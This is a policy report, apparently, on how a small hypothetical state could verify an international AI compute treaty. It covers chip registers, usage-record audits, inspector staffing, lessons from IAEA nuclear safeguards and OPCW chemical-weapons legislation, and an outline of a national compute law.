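A site could pass every check so far and still have broken the treaty, because a count of chips doesn't show what they computed. To find out more, the authority would start with the company's own records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report twice a year how much compute each customer used, according to the formula

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators.

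A customer who rents 10,000 of the chips for 30 days at 40% utilization uses about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the large training run. An official can compare this figure with the bills and job logs in a spreadsheet. A customer could avoid notice by renting the same amount from each of ten companies in ten countries. Lomara would see only one of the ten rentals, so the international inspectorate would have to add them up, which it could do only if every state identified customers in the same way.

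The official can also add up the reports to check whether they account for the whole site. In 30 days, 67,000 chips provide about 48 million chip-hours. Suppose the customers' declared work comes to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilization, that work needs 28 million chip-hours, which leaves 20 million for something else. If the customers' programs were badly tuned and ran at only 25%, the same work would need 44 million, leaving about 4 million. From these totals, the official can't tell a hidden training run from a badly tuned program. Baker and colleagues, who work through several versions of this calculation, suggest helping honest operators reach the efficiency it assumes, or comparing the pattern of power draw with the pattern expected for the declared work. Lomara would have to borrow people to do either.

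The records may also be false, and the tools that would expose a careful forgery aren't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. The strictest level of audit, with short-notice visits, laboratory tests that destroy sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, isn't feasible yet. These are the main missing tools:

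- **Trusted computers.** A verifier would repeat small parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues list the small, jointly secured clusters needed for this among the things that governments still have to build.
- **Network recorders.** Devices would log the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Logging all of it would mean redesigning equipment that belongs to the chip makers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a research method for collecting such evidence, but it doesn't cover chips that nobody has declared.
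- **Chips that certify their own work.** Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a determined government.
- **Code review.** *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit the code of training runs on monitored clusters to inspectors, and that software do much of the reading to protect secrets. Even with good software, someone would have to judge the doubtful cases, which is more than a small authority could manage.

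One proposal would suit Lomara better. Scher describes dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. The site could still answer text questions with existing models, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would need cameras and someone who can recognize network equipment, but wouldn't have to read code. However, the limits could also rule out image and video services, and developers might find ways to train over slow links. The proposal also makes sense only if the treaty bans large training runs at that site. Lomara might accept the drawbacks if it can't hire anyone to examine software.

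Until better tools exist, the usage records are still worth reading. Most of the research assumes that a whole government is trying to cheat, but Lomara's authority is checking a company. To falsify its logs, the company would have to make them agree with its bills, its electricity use and its customers' accounts, and it would risk losing its license. The foreign inspectorate has less reason to trust the records, because Lomara's government might have helped forge them.

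### Questions and secrets

Interviewing staff costs little and needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues reason that a large group has trouble keeping a lie consistent, and point out that hundreds of people contribute to a major model. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's contributors. But hardly any of these people would be in Lomara. The local employees would be technicians, electricians and guards, who may never have heard the model's name. They can still say whether trucks took racks away at night or whether there is a hall they aren't allowed to enter. A tax auditor or labor inspector already knows how to question people separately and compare their answers.

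In a small town where the data center is the main employer, few people will accuse it openly. They should be able to write to the international inspectorate anonymously, since their own government earns money from the site. Officials may face economic pressure too. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 policy brief from the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias notes that foreign governments threatened tariffs in response to the EU's demands on AI companies. Most developing countries would find such threats much harder to withstand than the EU does.

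The company also has good reasons to worry about the authority, because the register shows where tens of thousands of valuable chips are, and the logs show who its customers are and how much they buy. The authority should collect only what it needs, which means totals for each customer and never the models or their training data. Site staff accompany nuclear inspectors, who read the logs of measuring devices on the premises. Lomara could likewise read the job logs in a locked room at the data center and take away only the totals, with code numbers instead of customer names. It should not keep its own database on a cloud service that the inspected company runs.

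After each visit the authority writes a report, which in Avellar and Grunewald's version contains the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and what should happen next. Much of this work is clerical, but it has to be done carefully because the next declaration to the inspectorate depends on it.

### How many people

Verifying one 100 MW site would take roughly 208 days of staff time a year, about one person's working year. On a full visit, two pairs of inspectors would need about two days for the 298 checks, plus three days each for preparation, records, interviews and writing up. That makes 20 days of staff time per visit, or 80 a year if they visit every quarter. The other 128 days might go to usage records (36), new shipments and replacement chips (30), reporting (30), interviews between visits (20) and meter checks (12).

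One person can't do the job, because nobody has all the skills and somebody has to answer the inspectorate when that person is ill. The size of the office therefore depends mostly on the range of skills it needs and how many people it takes to cover absences.

| Role | Full-time posts | Where Lomara might find the person |
|---|---|---|
| Head and treaty contact | 1 | Foreign or energy ministry |
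| Declarations officer, who keeps the register and deputizes | 1 | Customs |
| Inspectors | 2 | Customs, telecoms or workplace safety |
| Data center engineer | 1 | A university computing center or a telecoms company |
| Electrical engineer | 0.25 | Energy ministry |
| Lawyer | 0.5 | Justice ministry |
| Information security officer | 0.5 | Central bank or the government's computer service |
| Administrator | 1 | Civil service |

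This comes to 7.25 posts, held by nine people. The two inspectors, the declarations officer and the data center engineer would form the two pairs for visits, while the head stays reachable by phone. A second site would add roughly another year of work, which the same people could probably do.

A treaty that requires inspectors to be present at all times would need far more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites as a precedent the American rule that meat plants may slaughter animals only when government inspectors are present. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so keeping one inspector on site day and night takes about five people. For Lomara, that would be more than the rest of the technical staff combined. Cameras would be cheaper, and Scher considers them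 feasible within a year.

### Are there enough skilled people?

Dias finds that skills for testing AI systems are scarce everywhere and much scarcer in developing countries. Training there often costs more than people can afford, universities offer few courses, and skilled workers leave for better pay in richer countries. Bodies that certify products lack the money and staff to take on AI. Dias puts the initial budgets for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, while the American AI safety institute received $82 million in 2025 and the British one received $65 million.

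This evidence only partly applies to Lomara. The brief draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and it gives no figures on vacancies or salaries. It covers AI assurance, which means judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, for example whether it treats people fairly in a local language. Someone who can do that may know nothing about servers, and some of the authority's work, such as checking serial numbers, can be done by a customs officer who doesn't know how a model works. Even a poor government already employs people who could fill most of the posts in the table, though they will need training and their ministries may not want to let them go.

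The data center engineer would be hard to replace. Lomara may have only a few people who can read a job log from a large AI cluster, and most of them probably work for the company or hope to. If the engineer leaves, the others can keep updating the register and checking serial numbers, but nobody will be able to tell whether the usage records make sense. Lomara should train a second person from the start, perhaps one of the inspectors, and arrange to borrow an engineer from another country in the meantime.

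## Assessing a weak national system and closing its gaps

Lomara would build its authority from nothing. Most states under IAEA safeguards already have one, though some of these authorities do the job badly. The IAEA has a routine for identifying what a weak authority lacks and a programme for supplying it. Governments could adapt both for AI compute.

### How a state keeps its nuclear accounts

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. It requires the government to maintain an SSAC, its system for keeping track of that material. According to Homeland Security Today's *IAEA Launches New Initiative to Strengthen Accounting and Control of Nuclear Material*, an SSAC can include measuring how much material operators have received, produced, shipped or lost. A national authority runs the SSAC, and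 in some regions a joint body, such as the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, also takes part.

The central calculation resembles stocktaking in a shop:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg, ships 90 kg and finds 529 kg at the end. One kilogram is unaccounted for. If the plant's scales can be off by 0.2%, the closing figure alone could be wrong by about 1 kg, so the gap may be only measurement error. If the gap is larger or recurs every year, a good national authority asks the plant to explain it before sending the figures to the IAEA.

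*The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)* (Aparo, Derrough et al., 2021) describes setting up a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) as creating the authority, writing the laws and regulations, and establishing the accounting procedures. An authority therefore needs more than accounting skills.

### What the IAEA finds wrong

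Every year the IAEA's staff report to its Board of Governors on how safeguards worked in each state. The Board publishes the conclusions, but the detailed chapters are restricted. The blog Arms Control Law has posted the full text of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), which includes counts of the faults of national authorities. The counts are seven years old, and some states have surely improved since.

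| Fault | IAEA count for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Missing declarations | 23 states sent none of the declarations due under their additional protocols, and 16 of them had never sent any |
| Late declarations | 18 states, ten of them repeatedly |
| Weak checks on operators | 20 states with at least one nuclear facility had limited ability to check operators' figures |
| Inaccurate figures | 21 accounting areas inside facilities showed biased measurements, poor measurements or poor bookkeeping |
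| Gaps in the law | About a quarter of states, including ten with a nuclear facility |
| Nobody to answer | A quarter of states with a small quantities protocol had no responsive contact |
| Visa problems for inspectors | About a tenth of states |

An additional protocol is an extra agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access. A small quantities protocol reduces the duties of a state with little or no nuclear material.

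The IAEA also found authorities without enough legal power, resources, technical skill or independence from the operators, though it didn't count them. Independence matters because an official who finds an error in the books of a reactor run by their own ministry has to report on colleagues or superiors. An AI authority inside Lomara's energy ministry would have a similar problem, since the ministry sells electricity to the data center.

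These faults took up the IAEA's time, because inspectors had to chase missing papers or do extra work to reach their goals, but none led it to suspect a weapons programme. Improvement was slow. In 2019 IAEA staff picked 19 states that had never sent a first report or declaration, worked out why, and planned help for each. By the time of the report, one of the 19 had sent its first inventory and another its first declaration.

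The IAEA's conclusions about states are much more favourable than its list of their faults would suggest. The Egyptian news site Elbalad reports that for 2025 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and reached a conclusion for 179 of them. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, and was still evaluating whether it could conclude the same for another 63 with additional protocols, according to a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. A state can therefore keep poor records and still get a favourable conclusion, because the inspectors make up for some of its failings. An AI inspectorate would find it harder to make up for poor records, since it could count the chips itself but could not recover a usage log that nobody kept.

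### An exemption that lasted too long

The IAEA reached no conclusion for 11 states because they still had the old version of the small quantities protocol. Many countries have no reactor and hardly any nuclear material, perhaps only the depleted uranium that shields some hospital equipment. Making them follow the full procedures seemed wasteful, so the standard protocol of 1974 suspended most of those procedures.

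The original small quantities protocol suspended too many safeguards requirements. A state under it doesn't have to send the IAEA a first report on its nuclear material, and the IAEA can't carry out inspections there. Inspectors therefore have little means of checking whether the state still qualifies for the exemption. In 2005 the IAEA Board decided that this was a weakness in the whole safeguards system and approved a new text that requires the first report, restores the right to inspect, and excludes any state that has or plans a nuclear facility.

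The change took effect for each state only once the IAEA had exchanged letters with its government. At the end of 2019, 32 states still had the old text. The number fell to 15 by the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and to 11 a year later. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA says it can no longer draw conclusions for these states, partly because they have had so many years to amend the text.

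An AI treaty would probably also have light rules for states with few chips. These rules should still require a contact person, a first report and a right of entry for inspectors. The exemption should end automatically when a company applies to build a data center above the treaty's size limit, so that nobody has to negotiate its removal. A nuclear plant takes many years to build, which leaves time to negotiate by letter, but the Johor campus in Malaysia took little more than three years.

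### An advisory mission, step by step

A government that wants help with its SSAC can request an IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) mission. Yamada describes how these missions work in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*.

Before the visit, the state assesses itself. The IAEA added criteria for this self-assessment to its guidelines in 2021, and Bangladesh was the first to use them, in 2022. Officials have to go through their own files, which probably exposes some gaps that foreign experts would need days to find.

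A team of IAEA staff and outside experts reviews the system in long discussions with the state's representatives, and it may visit sites to see how people handle nuclear material. In July 2024, for example, a team in Cameroon visited a site in Douala that uses nuclear material but is not a nuclear facility.

The team then puts its recommendations and suggestions into a confidential report to the state. Confidentiality encourages officials to admit problems they might hide if rival governments could read the results. But it also makes it hard for a parliament or a neighboring country to tell whether the government acted on the advice.

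Finally, the state and the IAEA agree on an action plan. The service is advisory, so a state that does not act on the plan faces no penalty.

### COMPASS, from selection to closing review

After a mission, a state may know what is wrong and still lack the people or money to fix it. The IAEA launched COMPASS in September 2020 to combine diagnosis with several years of help. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* page.

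The pilot ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. It comprised 96 activities, an average of about 14 per state. For the first regular cycle, from 2024 to 2026, the IAEA selected Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Its staff and the state's officials set priorities in six areas, which the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* lists:

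- laws and regulations
- accounting for nuclear material, controlling it and reporting on it
- export and import controls
- the system that stores and manages the SSAC's information
- national inspections and help for IAEA inspectors
- resources, recruitment and training

The ISSAS mission is supposed to supply the findings, which the IAEA then turns into a workplan with dates and performance indicators. This order wasn't always followed. The IAEA describes the four workplans as finished in the first year, 2024, but the mission to Bolivia didn't take place until March 2025.

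Next, the IAEA matches each state with up to three partner states that have relevant experience. The progress brief lists 18 partner states plus the European Commission. The partners lend experts, review draft rules and host visits. For instance, the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator reviewed Bangladesh's framework for import and export controls, according to WAM's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). Saudi Arabia received assistance in the COMPASS pilot and then helped fund the next cycle, so even a rich state can lack particular skills. The OPCW also pairs authorities through mentoring.

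Eight of the 16 activities the IAEA counted in 2024 were kick-off events and meetings with individual states. The others included workshops on Bangladesh's regulations and Ghana's procedures, and a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant. The IAEA counted 20 activities from July 2024 to June 2025, including some from the 2024 count. A mock inspection is probably more useful than several meetings, because it tests whether staff can find the right records and get the inspectors into the site.

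IAEA staff compare each state's progress with its workplan every quarter, and a final report is due at the end of the cycle. In November 2026 Massimo Aparo, the head of IAEA safeguards, cited the completion of the cycle as one of the advances since 2022, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA also plans to study the lasting effects on the states' systems, which will be a better test than checking whether all the planned courses took place.

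### What Malaysia gained, and who reports it

Malaysia, one of the pilot states, has a research reactor but no nuclear power plant. In the IAEA's summary of the pilot, also titled *COMPASS*, Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official at Malaysia's Department of Atomic Energy, says the programme helped the department identify gaps in how it carried out safeguards. Over two years, the department then reviewed its regulations, wrote technical guidelines and license conditions, and improved its staff training.

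The license conditions may be the most useful part for a state with a slow parliament. A regulator can often add a duty to an existing license, such as reporting every transfer of material within a week. An operator that doesn't comply risks losing its license. Malaysia's Data Centre Task Force could do the same for AI by requiring a chip register before it approves a site. Officials who went through COMPASS could help the task force design the register, though they work in a different part of the government and would have to learn about servers.

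The Malaysian account doesn't establish how well the new rules work. It gives no figures for late reports before and after the programme, and it comes from an official whose department received the help, on a page of the organization that gave it. Most of the other evidence for COMPASS also comes from people involved in the programme. The IAEA produced the progress brief, and it also claims that the pilot led to "new laws, regulations and/or procedures across the seven States", which could mean an act of parliament in one country and a revised form in another. Aparo, Derrough and colleagues (2022), who report that the pilot built a network of experts, all worked for the IAEA. The account of the help to Bangladesh comes from the regulator that provided it. These people know the programme best and may well be right, but they have reasons to present it favourably.

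A few changes are easier to check. In 2024 Bolivia adopted the new small quantities protocol and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol. But Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone also adopted the new text that year, and none of them was in COMPASS, so the programme may have had little influence on Bolivia's and Saudi Arabia's decisions. The IAEA could run a better test with data it already has, because its yearly report records how each state submits its accounts. It could compare how late the seven pilot states' accounts were before 2020 and after 2023, then do the same for similar states that received no such help.

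### A gap assessment for AI compute

A similar assessment could work for AI compute. The version proposed here uses the IAEA's six areas and adds a seventh for usage records, which have no close nuclear equivalent. The last column shows the assessment for Lomara before its government took any action.

| Area | Question | Test during the visit | Lomara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Can an official demand records and enter the site? | Ask to see the clause, and when somebody last used it | No such power |
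| Register and reports | Does the state have its own count of accelerators? | Look for 59 randomly chosen chips in the racks | Only the company's figure |
| Imports and exports | Does customs record serial numbers and resales? | Follow one shipment from the port to the rack | Shipments but no serial numbers |
| Information system | Who can read and change the register? | Ask for the access list and restore a backup | Meter readings and shipping files in separate offices |
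| Inspections | Can the state receive inspectors at short notice? | Hold a mock inspection with a day's warning | Nobody to take the call |
| Staff and money | Does the state pay the staff itself? | Check the payroll | No posts |
| Usage records | Must the operator keep job logs, and for how long? | Ask for the logs of one day six months ago | The company decides |

Each row has a practical test because officials may describe a system that exists only on paper. As calculated earlier, if 5% of the chips were missing, checking 59 would reveal a loss 95% of the time. If the state has no register, the team can do the same check using the company's list, which would show Lomara how far it can trust the company's figure for now.

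Lomara would ask for the assessment and spend a month answering the questions itself. Then a team of four could visit for a week: a customs officer, a data center engineer, a lawyer and someone who has received inspectors in another field, such as nuclear safeguards. The team would give its findings to the government in confidence, since a list of unguarded doors and missing registers would also help thieves. But the government should publish which areas it failed and a deadline for fixing each one. Six months later, two of the four would return and repeat the failed tests. If the mock inspection fails again, more courses are unlikely to help, and the government should say what else is preventing it from passing.

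Lomara can't fix everything at once, so it should start with the gaps that allow evidence to be lost. It can count the chips next year, and the energy ministry will still have this year's meter readings. But if the company deletes its job logs every 30 days, nobody will be able to reconstruct what the site did in March. The first measure should be an order or license condition requiring the company to keep its logs for five years. India already requires its data centers to keep customer records for that long. Lomara can issue the order without an inspector, but it will need one to check whether the company complies.

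The assessment also has to be quick. In the 2024 COMPASS cycle, the IAEA allowed about seven months to assess needs and another two to write the workplans. A company could finish much of a data center hall in that time. Lomara should ask for an assessment when it receives the building application, or earlier if the energy ministry hears that a company is looking for a site.

### Where the nuclear model breaks down

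The stocktaking formula works well for chips. If Lomara's data center starts the year with 20,000 accelerators, receives 1,500, scraps 240 and ends with 21,200, then 60 are missing. Unlike the uranium, chips are counted rather than weighed, so the difference can't be a measurement error. Someone miscounted, lost a delivery note or took the chips.

A chip can stay in its rack while its user changes. Suppose a site has 20 customers at any time and each rents for a month, which makes 240 rentals a year. A yearly declaration that lists the customers on 31 December would cover 20 of those rentals, or 8%, and a quarterly one would cover a third. To identify every user, the state would need a report on each rental, with its start and end dates.

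Even the IAEA's rules for reporting changes would be too slow for chip rentals. A state must report a transfer of nuclear material within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happens. Under the same rule, a chip rental that began on 1 March could go unreported until 30 April. A customer who rented all of Lomara's enlarged 100 MW site on 1 March could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 43 days, by 13 April, so large rentals would need to be reported in advance.

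Computation is even harder to account for because it leaves no material to measure. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a state holds, but for computation they have only the logs and the electricity meter, which may not distinguish a hidden training run from a badly tuned program. A clean gap assessment would show that Lomara keeps good records, but it would be much weaker evidence that the state has nothing to hide than a clean nuclear account would be.

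An AI mission would also have trouble finding experienced reviewers. ISSAS can call on outside experts because many countries have run safeguards authorities for decades. No government has yet declared AI compute to an international inspectorate, so the first reviewers would have to come from customs services, nuclear regulators and data center companies, and each would know only part of the job. Until there is a treaty to measure Lomara against, the mission can establish whether Lomara knows how many chips it has, who rents them and where the logs are, but not whether that would be enough to satisfy the other members.

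## Drafting the law and getting it adopted

The first gap in Lomara's assessment was that no official had legal authority to demand the data center's records or go inside. Joining a treaty would not close that gap on its own. A treaty binds governments, so the company's guards could lawfully turn away an official who had only the treaty to show them.

How much new law a government must pass to carry out a treaty depends on its legal system. In a monist system, national and international law form one body of law, and courts can apply a treaty directly. According to the OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001), such a state may need no separate law to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, depending on what its penal code and customs rules already contain. In a dualist system, such as Britain's, a treaty creates no duties for private people until parliament passes an act.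 Most monist states probably need some new legislation too, because the Convention requires governments to punish offenders but doesn't set prison terms, and courts generally can't impose a sentence that no law provides for.

According to *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003), the domestic law has to oblige people to give the National Authority the information it needs for declarations, and settle inspectors' right of entry and legal immunities before they arrive. It also lets the state prosecute, as British prosecutors could under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 when police believed they had found traces of the poison ricin in north London. Sims adds that a law creates officials with a professional interest in the treaty's survival, though he admits this benefit is harder to pin down. In a busy ministry, such an official may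 be the only person who reminds the minister of the next deadline.

### The seven initial measures

In 2013 the members of the OPCW agreed on new criteria for judging national laws, because they considered the old ones obsolete. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), which covers the year to 31 July 2025, lists these initial measures:

1. definitions of terms such as "chemical weapon" and "toxic chemical"
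2. controls on toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports of the listed ones
3. a ban on the activities that the Convention forbids
4. penalties for breaking the law
5. the extension of these criminal laws to the state's citizens abroad
6. a legal basis for issuing detailed regulations
7. a National Authority

The last is the easiest because a minister can give the job to an existing office. By July 2025 every member except Somalia had done so, but only 132 of the 193 had reported fully extending their criminal law to citizens abroad.

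A state with declarable chemical plants needs further measures. Its law must require the plants to report what they produce and, for some chemicals, what they process and consume. It must require a license for any plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, the group under the tightest controls. It must also give inspectors access, including for challenge inspections, oblige plant staff to help them, and protect confidential information. Many chemical treaty members can leave these measures for later because they have no such plants. Lomara already has a large data center, so its AI law would need rules on access and confidentiality from the start.

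### Where drafters get help

In early 2003, almost six years after the Convention took effect, only 42 members, or 28%, had laws covering all the key areas, according to the OPCW analysis that Sims cites. That spring, the first review conference decided that the members should adopt an action plan. It also asked governments to report what laws they had, what problems they had met and what help they needed (Spence 2005, *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*). The members adopted the plan in October 2003 and set November 2005 as the deadline for passing the missing laws. Many states missed it, and 63 have still not reported the full set of initial measures. The members also asked one another to send the OPCW the full text of their laws. By 2025, 159 had sent some or all of the text, so the OPCW's lawyers can check the wording themselves.

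A government that wants help can start by finding out what its existing laws cover. VERTIC's *Legislative Analysis Tools* has a survey template that divides the Convention into 163 measures, which officials can compare with the laws already in force. The template also covers related duties, such as those under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. VERTIC's *NIM publishes BWC and CWC legislation survey templates* (2021) describes a companion form for summarizing the findings and recommending changes. Drafters could write a similar template for compute before an AI treaty is agreed, since most proposals already include a chip registry and inspections.

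The drafters can then work from the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), which contains sample articles for every initial measure. The OPCW's *Model Implementing Legislation* page adds a checklist and a guide. A government without enough drafters can ask VERTIC for help. According to its *Legislative assistance to implement the CWC*, VERTIC works from London or sends people to the capital at no cost to the state.

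Once a draft exists, the OPCW's lawyers will compare each provision with the Convention. In the year to July 2025 they did this for six states and answered questions from two more. If written comments aren't enough, the OPCW can hold a legislative review forum, where the state's delegates and the lawyers go through them together, look for gaps and agree on the next steps. Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe each had one that year. The OPCW has also run internships that brought drafters to The Hague to work on their country's text, though none appear in the 2025 overview.

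When a bill is nearly ready, the OPCW can invite politicians through its Influential Visitors Programme. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, came to The Hague, raised its remaining questions about the bill and presented a plan for passing it. The country had no law by the end of that month, but it was too soon to judge the visit.

### Copying a model or fitting the text

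A state needs to adapt a model law to its own legal system, although copying one whole is quick and makes the law easy to check for the inspectorate that wrote the model. The OPCW's kit opens with a notice that its articles are illustrations, not provisions for governments to insert in their drafts. Only the state can fill in the blanks the kit leaves for the responsible office, the length of prison terms and the level of intent that makes an act a crime. One article gives the new act priority over any other law that conflicts with it. If Lomara's constitution ranks the protection of private premises above ordinary acts, its courts would ignore that article.

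The OPCW found that some states can't use all the sample definitions, either because their drafting style doesn't allow them or because the offences belong in a general penal code with no room for chemical terms. Some of these states have a clause that gives a treaty's terms the same meaning in domestic law, which may achieve the same result. The others have to explain to the OPCW how their courts would interpret the terms.

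The OPCW's *Legislation compendium*, a collection of laws from states that had reported complete legislation, shows how much these laws differ in form. Albania passed a single law on the Convention in 2003. Andorra's entry includes its penal code, a decree on firearms, an industrial safety law and a data protection law. By 2025 the OPCW recorded Albania as having all the initial measures and Andorra only some of them. This is weak evidence, since it covers only two countries and the criteria changed in 2013. But scattered provisions are hard to keep complete, because each ministry can amend its own part without telling the National Authority.

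Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that help works best when it fits each state's needs. Their organizations provide such help and asked for funding in the same statement, so they stand to benefit from this conclusion, but the trouble with definitions supports it.

VERTIC offers states a choice of amending existing laws, passing a law on one treaty, or passing a broad law covering several weapons treaties. Lomara has no computing law to amend, and a broad law would involve every ministry with a stake in chemicals, customs or nuclear material. A short act on AI compute alone seems best, with Lomara's own drafters writing the text and using a model law as a checklist.

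### Why drafts stall

By July 2025, 27 members of the OPCW had not reported any implementing law. All of them except Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had told the organization that a draft existed, so most of these governments had drafted a law but not passed it.

Some of the drafts may no longer exist, however. Only nine of the 27 states answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, and the OPCW mostly relied on older information for the others. Equatorial Guinea last sent an update in 2007 and Haiti in 2016. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia had given up on earlier drafts and were planning to start again.

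The OPCW gives several reasons for the delays. Some governments have more pressing business. Elections bring in new politicians, and officials have to explain the treaty to them. Ministries may disagree, fail to coordinate, or not know how to move the bill forward. In several countries staff change jobs often and leave poor records, so nobody follows up on the bill. Only a few countries report that they lack the expertise to draft it. The OPCW doesn't say how many states each reason applies to, and governments may be more willing to report an election as the cause than a disagreement between ministers.

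If this account is roughly right, sample articles and legal reviews mostly address one of the less common problems. The Influential Visitors Programme targets the politicians who decide what parliament debates, but it hosted only one state that year.

The delay can last decades. Five of the six AI host states compared earlier have all the initial measures for chemical weapons. Kenya, the sixth, has been a member since the Convention took effect in 1997, and 28 years later it had only a draft. It passed a data protection law in that time, so a shortage of lawyers probably doesn't explain the delay. An AI compute bill would go to the same parliament, although it might get more attention if a data center could bring in enough money.

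Việt Nam's leaders defended the country's 2026 law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction partly on economic grounds. According to Việt Nam News' *Legislators weigh WMD non-proliferation law to help with global integration*, the defence minister argued that it would help Vietnamese firms trade with the United States and the EU. The chairman of the National Assembly added that it would reassure foreign investors and improve the country's standing on money laundering. The minister also promised no new licensing, declaration or inspection requirements. Việt Nam News' *National Assembly passes law on preventing proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* reports that 473 of the 474 deputies voting approved the law on 23 August 2026.

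Lomara's minister could use the economic argument, since chip suppliers and cloud customers may prefer a host with clear rules. The minister couldn't make the promise, because an AI compute law consists largely of declarations and inspections. Việt Nam's margin is also a poor guide for a country with competitive elections.

The best time to introduce the bill is probably while the company is waiting for permission to enlarge its site. Ministers will already be discussing the data center, and the company will have a reason not to lobby against a law tied to its power connection.

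### When the controlled list changes

If a treaty can change, a state may need to update its law after passing it. In November 2019 the members of the OPCW added new entries to Schedule 1, including Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The change took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW's formal notice.

By 31 July 2025, more than five years later, the OPCW had recorded only 82 of its 193 members as having put the change into effect. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW, so some may have updated their laws without reporting it. These 99 include the 27 states with no reported law, and the other 72 had a law but no recorded update. In Eastern Europe, all 23 members had every initial measure, but the OPCW recorded the change as complete in only 12.

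The consequences for chemical weapons are limited, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. States that haven't updated their laws can still prosecute a poisoner if their general ban is sound, but they may lack the power to make companies report newly listed chemicals or get a license for them.

An AI law would depend much more on its numerical limits. Suppose Lomara's act makes customers give notice before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty's members later lower the limit to 10^25. At a third of its peak speed, Lomara's original hall of 20,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days. If parliament took five years to change the limit, the hall could complete about 100 such runs that Lomara's law did not require anyone to report. Lomara would be in breach of the treaty and have no legal power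 to ask the company what it was doing.

The OPCW has found four ways national laws refer to the list of chemicals. The table applies them to a list of AI limits.

| Where the law puts the limits | What has to happen after a change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In an annex to the act | Parliament amends the act | Years of delay |
| In regulations | A minister issues a new regulation | The minister forgets, or a company lobbies for delay |
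| In a national control list, such as one for exports | The office that keeps the list updates it | That office doesn't follow the AI treaty |
| In the treaty itself, to which the act refers | Nothing, if the act covers later versions | The constitution may not let a foreign body change domestic law, and companies may miss the change |

The OPCW doesn't report how quickly states using each method updated their laws, so this comparison rests only on how the methods work. Its kit offers a compromise for states that want the list in the act itself, letting the government amend that annex by regulation. The OPCW's *Checklist for the Legislator* also puts companies' duty to report in the act, while regulations normally set the thresholds for what they must declare.

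Some details are worth keeping in the act. *Депутатите приеха промени в регистрацията на дейности с токсични химикали* (OFFNews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bulgaria's parliament amended its chemical weapons law to include a list of registration documents previously set out in an ordinance. The amended law gives officials 30 days to issue a certificate and lets companies appeal against a refusal. Companies need that certainty, and the documents are unlikely to change whenever the treaty does. Lomara could put deadlines and appeals in the act, and limits expressed in FLOP or chip numbers in regulations.

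### An AI compute law in outline

The outline below, proposed for Lomara, follows the seven initial measures and adds the rules on entry and secrecy that a state needs if it has something to inspect.

| Initial measure for chemicals | Matching provision in Lomara's act |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | Accelerator, large data center, training run, operator and customer |
| 2. Controls and transfer reports | A register of sites and chips, import reports, usage logs, advance notice of large runs, and inspections |
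| 3. Prohibitions | No training that the treaty forbids, on any equipment, and no helping others to do it |
| 4. Penalties | Fines that grow with the value at stake, and prison for knowingly false declarations |
| 5. Acts abroad | Coverage of Lomara's citizens abroad and of foreigners who use chips in Lomara remotely |
| 6. Regulations | Power to set the technical limits and update them when the treaty changes |
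| 7. National Authority | An office outside the energy ministry with its own budget |

**Definitions.** The act should define an accelerator by its computing speed and leave the threshold to regulations, because a list of product names would be out of date within a year or two. It should define the operator as whoever controls the chips, even if another company owns the building, as is planned at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia. Lomara can copy the kit's clause that gives undefined terms the meaning they have in the treaty.

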